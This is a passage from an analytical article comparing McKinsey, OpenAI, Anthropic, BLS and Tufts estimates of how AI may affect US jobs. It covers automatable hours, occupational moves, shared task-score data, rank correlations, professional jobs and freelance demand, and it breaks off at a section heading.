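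The 57% comes from what McKinsey calls the late scenario of its experts' estimates. The early scenario gives 65%. Both describe technology as of 2024, so they are probably too low for late 2026. McKinsey has not revised them. A European edition of Yee and colleagues' report, published in May 2026, repeats the US figures and gives 58% for ten European countries.

The September 2026 study found that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, according to Estrada's Fortune article, *McKinsey* (2026). That projection runs to 2035, whereas the 57% figure describes technology that already exists. The projection could refer to what machines will be able to do by then or to what companies will use them for.

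### Why 57% of hours isn't 57% of jobs

The percentage of a country's work hours that could be automated doesn't show how many whole jobs could be. In an economy of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, if software could do 20 hours of every job, half of all hours would be automatable but no job would be wholly automatable. If software could instead do all 40 hours of 50 jobs and none of the other 50, half of all hours would still be automatable, but half of the jobs would be wholly automatable.

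Jobs aren't necessarily safe in the first economy. Employers could combine the remaining halves of the jobs and produce the same output with 50 people. They could also keep all 100 and produce twice as much, if customers would buy the extra output. A hospital with 50 assistants can also reorganize their work more easily than a clinic with one.

Yee and colleagues use radiology as an example of a job that survived automation. The number of US radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI got much better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models. But many office workers lack both the licenses and the growing demand for their work that radiologists have.

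Yee and colleagues also sort occupations by who could do most of the work with existing technology:

| Who could do most of the work | Share of US workers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | Registered nurses, psychologists, firefighters |
| People with agents | 21% | Sales representatives, secondary school teachers, human resources specialists |
| People with robots | Under 1% | Insulation workers, drywall installers |
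| People with agents and robots | 5% | Receptionists, medical assistants, correctional officers |
| Agents | 30% | Accountants, software developers, lawyers |
| Robots | 8% | Stockers, welders, cooks |
| Agents and robots | 2% | Machine setters, bakers, library assistants |

McKinsey estimates that agents, robots or both could do most of the work in occupations that employ about 40% of workers, but it doesn't expect all these jobs to disappear. It puts accountants in the group where agents could do most of the work, though Ramírez and colleagues point out that BLS expects the profession to grow faster than average. Estrada reports that McKinsey expects AI to help people in law more often than it replaces them.

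### From hours to 11 million workers

The 2025 report leaves open whether the economy will create enough new jobs. Ramírez and colleagues address that question by modeling labor demand, the number of full-time workers (or the part-time equivalent) that employers need.

In McKinsey's base case, automation reduces labor demand by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs by 2035. Growth elsewhere creates about 41 million, according to Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*. Ramírez and colleagues expect an aging population and rising living standards to create work that is hard to automate, such as care. They expect the AI boom and the need to modernize infrastructure to require more construction and technology workers. They also expect AI to create jobs "that we cannot yet imagine", as earlier technologies did. The historical comparison is reasonable, but nobody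 can check this part of the forecast because it doesn't specify the jobs.

The 36 million jobs are about 23% of current employment, much less than the "more than half" of hours that AI could automate. Slow adoption may explain part of the difference. McKinsey also assumes that automating an hour of work doesn't remove an hour of labor demand, because companies can use some of the saved time for other work.

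Most of the 36 million would not have to change occupation either, because growth can replace lost work within the same occupation. If automation takes over the work of 20 out of 100 people in an occupation and new business creates work for 15, only five may need to leave. McKinsey estimates that roughly 11 million workers in total, or 7% of current employees, may need to change occupation.

The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million workers, or about 4% to 10% of employees, depending on how quickly companies adopt automation and how much it reduces their need for workers. The speed of adoption depends on wages, the cost of the technology, the time it takes to develop and government policy. Yee and colleagues warn that adoption may take decades. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and in 2023 only about one in five companies ran most of their software in the cloud, although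 it had been widely available since the mid-2000s. AI may spread faster, since many employees can start using it without new equipment.

Gioino notes that the 11 million is close to McKinsey's 2023 forecast of 12 million occupational changes by 2030. But the new estimate runs to 2035, so it implies a slower pace of about 1.1 million moves a year, compared with about 1.7 million for the earlier forecast, counting from its publication.

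News coverage also cites 770,000 moves a year, 3.6 times the historical rate. These are only the moves between broad occupational groups, such as from retail to health care, though Estrada describes them as changes of occupation. They add up to 7.7 million over a decade, or 70% of the 11 million. The pace isn't unprecedented, since about 788,000 workers a year made such moves between 2019 and 2022. But in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, two McKinsey partners argue that this surge would last longer, at least a decade compared with a year or two during the pandemic (Catlin, 2026).

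The 11 million is an estimate of how many workers may have to change occupation, not a forecast of unemployment. Some of them could switch without ever being out of work, and the estimate excludes people who lose a job and find another in the same occupation. It is therefore mostly a coincidence that the figure is close to Tufts' projection of 9.3 million lost jobs.

### Which occupations shrink and which grow

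McKinsey expects the largest job losses in office and administrative support, followed by retail and sales and by transportation and logistics. Much of this work is lower-paid. McKinsey expects most job growth to be in health care, construction and management.

Machines could take over about 80% of current work hours in office and administrative support by 2035. BLS's figures imply that this group has nearly 19 million jobs, so it would lose about 15 million if jobs fell in proportion to hours. That is more than the 11 million workers who would have to move across the whole economy in McKinsey's base case, so McKinsey must assume that automating most of these hours won't force workers to move.

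Ramírez and colleagues judge each possible move by whether the new occupation needs workers, how many of the required skills the worker already has, whether pay holds up and how long any legally required credential takes to get. Catlin gives three examples:

| Current job | Possible new job | Skill overlap | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant | Project manager | About 58% | Many employers want a bachelor's degree and a professional certification |
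| Packager | Production fabrication worker | About 52% | Training in assembly, drilling and specific equipment |
| Dishwasher | Home health aide | About 20% | New care skills and a month of instruction |

About one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half would face large skill gaps or lower pay, or would need additional credentials.

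The law requires a credential for 38% of growing jobs, and employers only prefer one for another 47%. McKinsey says that all 85% require a credential, which overstates the barrier. Employers could drop their preference if they had trouble hiring, and some of the harder moves would then become easier.

Many more people would stay in their occupations, but their work would change. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that over 70% of workers may have to spend more than 15% of their time on new tasks.

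### What outsiders can't check

McKinsey's conclusion that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces depends on a small difference between two large estimates. The net gain of 5 million jobs would disappear if the economy created 12% fewer new jobs than expected. Ramírez and colleagues attribute their range of 6 million to 16 million workers who may have to move to uncertainty about automation, so the range may not account for weaker growth than expected. They describe the results as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions".

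McKinsey's surveys of businesses give a reason to doubt that AI will cut jobs quickly. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Two thirds reported little or no change from AI, but 39% now expect cuts over the next year. Respondents may be overestimating again, or the cuts may be arriving later than companies planned. One year of results is too little to show what will happen by 2035.

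McKinsey also sells companies advice on making this transition. The McKinsey Global Institute says that McKinsey's partners pay for all of its research and that nobody outside the firm commissions it. This reduces the risk that a client could buy a particular result, but the partners earn their living from consulting. Yee and colleagues conclude that companies gain most by redesigning entire workflows, which is the kind of project consultants sell. The conclusion may still be right, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in how people see AI.

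McKinsey's focus on employers affects how it presents its numbers. Yee and colleagues estimate that automation could generate $2.9 trillion a year in economic value in the United States by 2030. This is the total of the wages for the hours that machines would take over in a middle scenario. Digital Planet also multiplies lost work by pay, but it calls the result lost income. Neither calculation includes what workers do with those hours, which determines whether they gain or lose the money.

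McKinsey's work is hard to check mainly because it includes little public detail about individual occupations. Yee and colleagues analyzed about 800, but they mostly publish results for 22 broad groups and the seven categories above, with a few examples of each. McKinsey doesn't appear to have released a full set of occupation scores, or a version of its adoption model that others could run. Mouchel and colleagues could test Anthropic's measure because Anthropic published its task data, but nobody can test McKinsey's estimates the same way. The US report lists welders among the workers whom robots could mostly replace, while the European edition puts them in the group for agents and robots together. European welders may do different tasks, or McKinsey may have changed its ratings, and it is hard to tell which from what has been published.

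## Occupations on which the measures agree, and the data they share

OpenAI, Anthropic and BLS all place customer service representatives in or near their most exposed group. McKinsey expects office support, the broad group that includes them, to lose more jobs than any other. There is much less published evidence that the measures agree on some other occupations often listed as exposed, such as telemarketers and proofreaders.

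The table below gives each publisher's own value or category. CBS News lists the percentages for Anthropic's most exposed occupations, and WrittenlyHub's *Tufts University Study Shows Content Professionals Among Most at Risk from AI* gives the Tufts figures for roofers and dishwashers. McKinsey's column shows whether it expects each occupation's broad group as a whole to shrink or grow by 2035. A dash marks a missing value. Anthropic, BLS and Digital Planet have data files that cover most occupations, so a dash in their columns doesn't mean they left the occupation out.

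| Occupation | OpenAI | Anthropic: observed exposure | BLS: relative exposure | Tufts: projected job loss | McKinsey: broad group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | High automation risk | 70% | Very high | – | Office support, shrinking |
| Data-entry keyers | High automation risk | 67% | – | – | Office support, shrinking |
| Market research analysts | – | 65% | Very high | 35% | – |
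| Bookkeeping clerks | High automation risk (some) | – | – | – | Office support, shrinking |
| Proofreaders | High automation risk | – | – | – | Office support, shrinking |
| Telemarketers | High automation risk | – | – | – | Sales, shrinking |
| Construction laborers | Less immediate change | – | – | – | Construction, growing |
| Roofers | Less immediate change | – | – | Under 1% | Construction, growing |
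| Dishwashers | Less immediate change (many food-service jobs) | 0% | – | Under 1% | – |

The evidence is strongest for customer service representatives, because three publishers rate that specific occupation. The evidence for data entry is also good, and BLS separately projects job losses for data-entry keyers and bookkeeping clerks.

For telemarketers and proofreaders, the table has only OpenAI's classification and McKinsey's forecast for a large group of jobs, which is too little to count as agreement among five measures. Market research analysts appear less often in news coverage of at-risk jobs, but three publishers give them a high value.

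The occupations at the bottom all involve manual work. McKinsey may disagree about dishwashers, whom it gives as an example of workers who might move to another occupation. It includes robots in its estimates, while the other four publishers mostly consider software.

### Four publishers use the same 2023 scores

Most of the five publishers share important data sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own data. The most widely used are the 2023 task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which rate whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

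| Source | Where the publishers use it |
|---|---|
| 2023 task scores | OpenAI's groups and realized exposure; Anthropic's observed exposure; BLS categories; Tufts' exposure ranking |
| Claude use | Anthropic's observed exposure; BLS categories; Tufts' job-loss projection |
| Copilot use | BLS categories; Tufts' job-loss projection |
| Ability-based measure by Felten and colleagues | BLS categories; Tufts' exposure ranking |
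| ChatGPT use | OpenAI's realized exposure |

BLS uses the 2023 scores directly. It also depends on them indirectly through the measure by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who applied the same test, and through Anthropic's measure, which uses the scores as a filter. Only the measures by Felten and colleagues and by Microsoft are independent of the 2023 scores.

The 2023 scores make up 46% of Digital Planet's exposure score when an occupation has all three of its components. The 2023 scores cover 91% of occupations, the machine-learning rating 70% and the ability-based measure 67%. When a component is missing, Digital Planet increases the weights of the others, so the 2023 scores count for 56% without the ability-based measure, 72% without the machine-learning rating and 100% without either. At least a fifth of all occupations have a 2023 score but no machine-learning rating, so for them the weight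 is 72% or more.

Digital Planet's projection of job losses starts from Claude and Copilot use and doesn't use the 2023 scores. The usage half of the BLS method also starts from Claude and Copilot use. The two publishers process the Claude data differently, but if Claude's users are unusual, both results will reflect that.

McKinsey's estimates appear to be the most independent, because McKinsey's description of its method mentions neither the 2023 scores nor any AI company's usage records. Its forecast for office support therefore helps confirm that clerical work is exposed. But outsiders can't verify this independence, and a forecast for a broad group of occupations is weak evidence about a single one, such as proofreading.

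All five measures, including McKinsey's, use O\*NET. If O\*NET leaves out an important part of a job, all five are likely to miss it.

### How one wrong score can affect several measures

An imaginary scheduling clerk spends 40% of the week answering phone calls, 30% writing confirmations and 30% greeting visitors. In this example, the raters in 2023 scored writing confirmations 1 and greeting visitors 0. They also scored phone calls 0, because they were thinking of models that handled only text. AI can now halve the time the calls take, so their score should be 1.

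The old score affects four publishers' results:

- OpenAI puts the clerk's theoretical exposure at 30% instead of 70%. That is below its cutoff, whether the cutoff is 37.5% or 50%, so the clerk lands in the group with less immediate change.
- Anthropic gives phone calls a zero even if thousands of companies use Claude to answer them. If all the AI use in this job is automated, observed exposure is 30% instead of 70%.
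- BLS gets ranks that are too low from both Eloundou and Anthropic, and probably from Eisfeldt and colleagues, since their rater was also a text-only model from 2023.
- Tufts' exposure score falls by about 0.18 if all three components are available, and by 0.40 if the 2023 score is the only one.

Four publishers would agree that the clerk has little exposure, but all four would have relied on the same mistake. The mistake would not affect McKinsey's estimate or Tufts' job-loss projection.

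Scores that are too high matter less, because some measures have a later step that can correct them. Court reporters have a score of 0.96 in the 2023 data, and Digital Planet ranks them seventh of 757 occupations for exposure. When Mouchel and colleagues had newer models rate the tasks again, the score fell to 0.21. Richmond notes that in most places the law requires a person to certify each transcript, which should keep court reporters out of OpenAI's high-risk group. In Anthropic's measure, their tasks count only if people use Claude for them.

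Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a similar correction for a task wrongly scored 0, which is another reason to trust Anthropic's high scores more than its low ones.

Tasks wrongly scored 0 may still be uncommon, since Anthropic found very little Claude use for tasks with that score. In the new ratings by Mouchel and colleagues, scores rose by 0.05 or more for only 7% of occupations and fell by at least that much for 65%. Most of the changes involved tasks that had needed extra software in 2023. The newer models less often gave credit for software that nobody had built, so the lower scores don't mean that AI has become less capable.

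### How closely the rankings match

No study appears to have compared the final results of all five publishers. Outsiders can't make that comparison for every occupation, because OpenAI and McKinsey haven't published complete lists. Several studies compare some of the underlying measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put occupations in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

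Mouchel and colleagues compare the 2023 scores with Anthropic's observed exposure and with their own new ratings. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) builds an index from language models' ratings and compares it with older measures. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compare data from different AI companies with each other and with a survey of workers.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
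| 2023 scores and Anthropic's observed exposure | 0.70 |
| 2023 scores and the new ratings by Mouchel and colleagues | 0.91 |
| Index in *Nine Raters, One Index* and the 2023 human ratings | 0.76 |
| The same index and the ability-based measure by Felten and colleagues | 0.80 |
| The same index and an older measure of exposure to robots | −0.47 |
| Editions of Anthropic's Claude data with one another | 0.84 to 0.98 |
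| AI companies' data and workers' own reports of AI use | 0.41 at most |

The 0.70 correlation supports both measures less than it appears to, because part of it is automatic. An occupation made up of tasks with a 2023 score of 0 must rank at the bottom of both. The 2023 scores barely predict which of the remaining tasks people give to Claude, so much of the correlation probably comes from the easy distinction between office jobs and manual ones.

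The correlation of 0.80 with the measure by Felten and colleagues is more informative, because a different method and different raters produced a similar ranking. Their measure predates ChatGPT and uses no task scores.

The 0.91 correlation suggests that the overall order of occupations hasn't changed much since the 2023 scores. But that is with software-dependent tasks counted at half weight. If only tasks the model can do unaided count, the correlation falls to 0.54. The number of exposed workers depends even more on this choice. By the 2023 scores, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations with exposure above 50% if software-dependent tasks don't count, compared with 74.1 million if they count in full. Two publishers can therefore agree on which occupations are most exposed but report very different numbers of exposed workers.

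Individual occupations can also change rank substantially even when the overall correlation is high. Yin and Ogut found a correlation of 0.85 between the first and fifth editions of Anthropic's Claude data, which were 14 months apart, yet 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. A correlation of 0.70 between two different measures allows even more disagreement, so it can't confirm the position of any one occupation.

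The negative correlation with robot exposure means that occupations with little exposure to language models tend to have more exposure to robots. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds the same pattern with a newer robot measure, which correlates at 0.79 and 0.77 with two other robot measures but negatively with measures of exposure to language models. The low values for roofers and dishwashers are good evidence that chatbots can't do most of their work, but they don't show that the jobs are safe from other kinds of automation. Digital Planet also reduces its projected losses for physical jobs, in some cases to zero, so its figures of under 1% may partly reflect that reduction.

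### What Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT data add

Comparing usage data from three companies can reveal errors that come from the makeup of one company's customers. Yin and Ogut report that Copilot's users are closer to the workforce as a whole than Claude's are. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 52% of business use of Claude through the API.

The Copilot data are also the best check on the 2023 scores, because Microsoft's measure doesn't exclude tasks that the raters considered infeasible. They seem to support the scores for customer service representatives. BLS averages the occupation's Anthropic and Microsoft ranks, so a low Microsoft rank would have made it hard for the occupation to reach the top category. But the Copilot data come from about 200,000 conversations in September 2024, so they provide little evidence about newer uses of AI.

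ChatGPT data are the only usage data in OpenAI's framework, and none of the other four publishers uses them. Richmond reports growing AI use in office and administrative work, law, and education, which gives some separate support for the exposure of clerical jobs. But Richmond publishes realized exposure only for broad groups, so outsiders can't use it to check the exposure of data-entry keyers or proofreaders. It also counts only tasks that the 2023 scores class as exposed, so it can't identify tasks that those scores wrongly class as unexposed.

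All three companies use AI to match conversations to standard descriptions of work, which can produce similar errors in each dataset. Yin and Ogut cite a finding by Bick and colleagues that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations with that task. Many of these conversations probably come from people editing their own emails or reports. Proofreaders could therefore look heavily exposed in usage data even if few of them use ChatGPT and nobody has replaced them with it. OpenAI's cap limits how much the extra conversations can raise the score, but the task can still count as fully realized.

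The same research found that the most common 5% of tasks account for 57% of AI use in chat data but only 19% in a survey of workers, so chat data may exaggerate the exposure of occupations that contain a few very general tasks.

Yin and Ogut tried to correct for Claude's unusual mix of users. They built a version of Anthropic's measure that weights the 2023 scores by each occupation's share of Claude conversations, then replaced those shares with shares of US employment. Customer service representatives rose 145 places, to the top of the ranking, and statistical assistants fell 340. The new weights favor any occupation that employs many people, so the rise is weaker evidence of customer service's exposure than it seems. The correction also almost halved the association between the measure and BLS's projected job growth, so part of that association may come from who uses Claude.

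All three companies' data correlate only weakly with workers' own reports, at 0.41 at most, which is a reason for caution about the company data. Some of the mismatch may come from the survey, since a national sample includes too few people from most detailed occupations to give precise estimates. Some of the company measures are also shares of conversations, which grow with the size of an occupation, while the survey measures the proportion of an occupation's workers who use AI.

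## Disagreement over professional and technical jobs

The measures agree more about clerical work than about the professions. All five publishers accept that AI can do a large part of what software developers, accountants and lawyers do, but they disagree about how this will affect employment. OpenAI expects cheaper services to attract new customers in some professions, and it expects legal duties or clients' needs to keep people employed in others. Digital Planet expects employers to need fewer professionals once each professional can do more.

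The table below lists computer programmers and software developers separately, as the official classification does. Programmers mainly write and test code to somebody else's specifications, while developers work out what users need and design the software. A dash marks a missing value.

| Occupation | OpenAI | Anthropic: observed exposure | BLS: relative exposure | Tufts: exposure score (0–100) | Tufts: projected job loss | McKinsey: who could do most of the work |
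|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Reorganize | – | Very high | 89.5 | – | Agents |
| Computer programmers | – | 75% | – | 97.1 | 55% | – |
| Writers and authors | – | – | – | Under 87 | 57% | – |
| Accountants | Reorganize | – | Very high | Under 87 | – | Agents |
| Lawyers | Reorganize | – | – | Under 87 | – | Agents |
| Teachers | Reorganize | – | – | Under 87 | – | People with agents (secondary school) |
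| Court reporters | – | – | – | 96.4 | – | – |

"Under 87" means that the occupation is not among Digital Planet's 20 most exposed, the last of which scores 86.7.

Digital Planet and Richmond disagree less about accountants, lawyers and teachers than their labels suggest. Digital Planet names all three professions among those "next in job risk", and Richmond also sees possible job losses in the group that will reorganize. Both therefore expect some pressure on these jobs and differ mostly on how much. For software developers, they also disagree about the direction of the effect.

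### Software developers and programmers

Programmers are near the top of every ranking that gives them a value, but developers' position is less clear. Anthropic's average for all computer and mathematical occupations is 33%. Programmers are far above that average, so the rest of the group must average below 33%.

Part of this gap may come from how Anthropic matches conversations to tasks. Each O\*NET task belongs to only one occupation, so when a developer asks Claude to fix a bug, the conversation may count toward a programmer's task because that task's wording is a closer match. The programmers' 75% could include a lot of work that developers do, and a lower score for developers wouldn't necessarily mean that AI does less of their coding.

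OpenAI's publications are inconsistent about developers. Richmond estimates that demand for their work is among the most elastic, which points to growth under the framework's rule. OpenAI's web summary instead lists them among the jobs that will reorganize, on the grounds that clients and institutions still need people to exercise judgment and take responsibility for decisions.

The framework can imply either a rise or a fall in developers' employment, depending on how much of the price of software goes to their pay. The most elastic estimate on Richmond's chart is −1.8. With that estimate, the simple model used earlier shows a 10% productivity gain raising employment by about 8% if developers' pay makes up the whole price. Employment falls if their pay makes up less than about 57% of the price and nothing else gets cheaper.

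In that case, the result would depend on whether the work needs a person. No law requires a licensed person to write most software, and the work isn't physical. Developers would be at high automation risk, unless the model that assigned the labels had labeled the work as needing a person to answer for the software. The same occupation could fall into any of three of OpenAI's four groups, depending on a price response that nobody has measured and a judgment about responsibility.

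Digital Planet lists software developers, management analysts and market research analysts as the occupations with the greatest total income loss, which it attributes to high salaries and the number of workers affected. A large, well-paid occupation can lead this list with a moderate percentage loss, so the ranking doesn't show that developers' jobs are the most at risk.

BLS, by contrast, projects growth for developers and for computer occupations as a whole. The two projections could both be correct, because Digital Planet counts only losses. If AI eliminated 20% of the roughly 1.7 million developer jobs, or 340,000, employers would have to create 515,000 new ones for the total to grow by the 175,000 that BLS expects. Even then, the developers who lost their jobs might not benefit, since the new jobs might require different skills.

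Developers could also keep their jobs but lose some of their pay advantage. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes how the consultancy PwC analyzed more than a billion job advertisements and sorted occupations by how AI changes the expertise they require. PwC puts software developers in a group where AI takes over expert tasks and the remaining work becomes less demanding. Advertised salaries in that group have grown by 26% since 2021, compared with 37% in jobs such as radiology, where AI takes over routine tasks and the remaining work involves more judgment and negotiation.

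The pay figures resemble those for Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, whose pay fell as their work came to require less expertise. But the number of clerks nearly tripled, while job postings in PwC's developer group have grown only half as fast as those in the other group. PwC's figures are averages for large groups of occupations on six continents, so they are weak evidence about American developers.

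### Court reporters

Court reporters are a clearer test of whether legal duties preserve jobs. They rank near the top in AI exposure, but most jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. Richmond calls this requirement strong near-term support for their continued employment.

Richmond doesn't assign court reporters to a group, but under the three questions in his flowchart, the occupation would reorganize. AI can do much of the work, so the occupation passes the exposure test. Demand for transcripts depends mainly on how many cases the courts hear, so cheaper transcripts would bring in little new work, and courts would need fewer reporters. But a person must certify the record, which keeps the occupation out of the high automation risk group.

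Requiring a person to certify every transcript protects court reporting as an occupation, but many jobs could still be lost, because the number of reporters needed depends on how long certification takes. Suppose 100 reporters each produce the record for one courtroom. If AI drafts the transcripts and each reporter can check and certify the records of two courtrooms, the same number of hearings requires only 50 reporters. A rule that a reporter must be present at each hearing would protect all 100 jobs.

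Digital Planet's method has no step for such a duty. Its reduction for physical work probably makes little difference for court reporters, who mostly sit. It exempts legislators because market forces don't set their numbers. The same is true of many court employees, whose numbers depend on public budgets and caseloads, but it doesn't exempt them.

Suppose, for example, that recording and transcribing make up 90% of a court reporter's yearly task repetitions and certifying makes up 10%. If AI does 94% of the recording and transcribing but none of the certifying, it takes over about 85% of the repetitions. Digital Planet's formula converts this to a 67% loss of jobs, assuming no change in expertise and no reduction for physical work. The formula treats certification as a tenth of the work, although a transcript without it may be useless to the court.

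The protection depends on the law, which a legislature could change to let courts certify recordings automatically. Legislatures have more reason to do this as transcription software improves. Many states may need longer than Digital Planet's two to five years to make that change, so its method probably overstates the near-term risk for this occupation.

### The case that augmentation leads to job losses

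Digital Planet counters optimism about the professions by arguing that AI can displace workers by helping them do their jobs. The Fletcher School summarizes this claim as "Augmentation Is a Displacement Pipeline." For example, a company whose analysts each produce a third more reports can avoid replacing the next analyst who leaves. Digital Planet adds that business leaders repeatedly say in surveys that they plan to use AI to hire less and replace workers.

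OpenAI's own figures partly support this argument. OpenAI doesn't expect new demand to make up for the labor AI saves in nearly four in five of the US jobs it considers highly exposed. New demand is therefore a good answer to Digital Planet for some professions but, by OpenAI's estimates, not for most.

Digital Planet supports the claim with projected losses, which are weaker evidence than actual employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest US payroll company and found that employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it.

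If AI made workers expendable just by helping them, employment should also decline in jobs where AI mostly augments workers. But the payroll records end in September 2025, so a slower effect is still possible. A company that stops replacing people who leave would take years to shrink noticeably.

### Bottlenecks

Exposure scores add up tasks, so a job that loses half its tasks to AI appears half eliminated. In *O-Ring Automation* (2025), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that this is wrong when tasks depend on one another. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Because one bad part can ruin an otherwise excellent product, their model calculates the value of the output by multiplying the qualities of all its tasks.

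A lawyer might divide the week equally between drafting documents and advising clients. If the quality of each task is 1, and the value of the week's work is the product of the two, the work is worth 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over the drafting at a quality of 0.8, and the lawyer spends the whole week on advice. If quality is proportional to time, the quality of the advice rises to 2, and the work is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Half of the lawyer's job would count as exposed under an exposure score, but the lawyer's time has become more valuable, even though the software drafts less well than the lawyer did.

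Advice is the bottleneck in this example because its quality depends on the lawyer's limited time. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way, and that workers' income can rise while AI takes over part of their work. The argument also explains why certification, the remaining tenth of a court reporter's job, could matter so much if a transcript is worth nothing without it.

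The protection weakens as software improves at the last task left to humans. If the software could also give advice at a quality of 0.8, it could produce work worth 0.64 without the lawyer, who would then add only 0.96. If the software's advice reached a quality of 2, the lawyer would add nothing. Professionals therefore need a task that they still do much better than machines, and AI is improving so quickly that it is hard to know how long any particular task will qualify.

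Even with bottlenecks, the number of jobs still depends on demand. The lawyer's work is worth 1.6 only if clients will pay for better advice. If they want the same advice as before, the lawyer can serve twice as many clients, and a firm with a fixed number of clients needs half as many lawyers. Gans and Goldfarb's model gives strong reason to think that a lawyer with AI is more valuable, but not that there will be as many lawyers.

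Teachers are a better case for the bottleneck argument. In the simple model, Richmond's low elasticities would mean that a 10% productivity gain reduces the number of teachers by 5% to 6%. But that model assumes the time saved lets each teacher serve more students. A teacher who spends an hour less on lesson plans still can't teach two classes at once, so the hour is more likely to go into better lessons or a shorter working week. Schools could respond with larger classes, but they could have done that without AI.

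### What happened to demand for freelancers

Freelance platforms provide some of the few measurements of how the labor market responds when writing and code become cheaper. Contracts are short, prices are public, and a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs, so effects should appear there sooner than in ordinary employment.

The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs* describes early research that found demand fell by 30% for freelance writers and 20% for coders after ChatGPT's release. Pay rates rose slightly, which led Xinrong Zhu, one of the researchers, to suggest that AI was mainly replacing short, simple jobs.

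More recent counts also show declines. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million jobs posted on Upwork in 2025, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Postings fell by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation. But they fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so AI is probably not the only cause. Translation postings also fell less than IT and networking postings, even though translation was the most exposed category on Upwork by the 2023 task scores.

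Comparing more exposed categories with less exposed ones removes much of this general decline. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, did this using 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. That figure may be slightly too high, because clients could have moved some spending to the less exposed categories, which would widen the gap between the two.

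A 7% decline more than three years after ChatGPT's release is far smaller than the losses of over 50% that Digital Planet projects for writers and programmers. The comparison is imperfect because the 7% is an average over several kinds of work and AI has kept improving. The decline also gives little support to the idea that cheaper output creates more work for people, since any new demand in these categories was too small to replace the work that clients stopped giving to freelancers.

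Clients may well have used more writing than before. A shop owner who used to buy ten product descriptions might now produce fifty with ChatGPT. This would count as strong demand under Richmond's elasticities, which measure how much more output customers want when the price falls. But no writer earns anything from those fifty descriptions, and elastic demand protects workers only if they still help produce the extra output.

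Siddiq and Zhang also found that profiles, credentials and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired in the exposed categories, while price became slightly more useful. From mid-2025 to early 2026, cheaper freelancers won about 7.9% more contracts than the earlier trend predicted. These results fit poorly with the bottleneck argument, because clients should care more about a freelancer's skill if AI makes the remaining human part of the work more valuable.

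One possible explanation is that many small jobs have no bottleneck, because AI can bring a cheap freelancer's work close enough to an expert's for the client's purposes. Another is that clients trust profiles less now that AI can write them. The Hustle mentions a consultant who received 300 applications for two jobs and believed ChatGPT had written more than 200 of them. The second explanation seems less likely, because ratings and credentials lost about as much predictive power as freelancers' descriptions of themselves, and AI can't easily produce a good work history.

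AI also creates freelance work. OpenAI and Upwork's November 2026 study found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Fixed-price budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same type of work and month, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Clients thus seem to be buying larger projects rather than paying more per hour.

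The study compares AI-related projects with others, so it can't show whether AI increased the total amount of work. Companies with larger budgets may also be more likely to ask for AI. Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. But in the study, posted rates were only 1.5% higher for AI-related projects than for others within the same type of work, so much of the 34% may reflect which fields use AI and which freelancers take these jobs.

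The fastest growth is in work made with AI. Allwork.Space reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings therefore rose by about 65%. These figures don't give a reliable price elasticity of demand. Dividing 90 by 13 would put it at about −7, several times the most elastic estimate on Richmond's chart, but clients wanted more of this work partly because AI could do new things, and earnings per contract may have fallen because the contracts got smaller.

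The evidence of falling demand is clearest for writers, and no law requires a person to write an article or an advertisement. The evidence for software is mixed, because demand for freelance coders fell early on while larger AI-related projects appeared. Freelance data are a poor guide to demand for lawyers, accountants and teachers, most of whom work in longer-term jobs or for clients who need someone to hold responsible.

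## Disagreement over lower-paid and physical jobs

The publishers disagree about whether lower-paid workers face more or less risk than professionals, whereas for professional work they mostly disagree about what AI will do to employment. Digital Planet calls 38% of American workers "AI-proof" and says they hold the country's lowest-paid jobs. Anthropic finds that the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47% more on average than the 30% with no observed exposure. But Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey expect more than 70% of declining employment to be in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale, compared with about 40% if it were spread evenly.

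A state would prepare for layoffs of programmers and editors if it relied on Digital Planet, but of clerks, shop workers and drivers if it relied on McKinsey. Much of the disagreement arises because the publishers counted different things.

### Why the pay figures point in different directions

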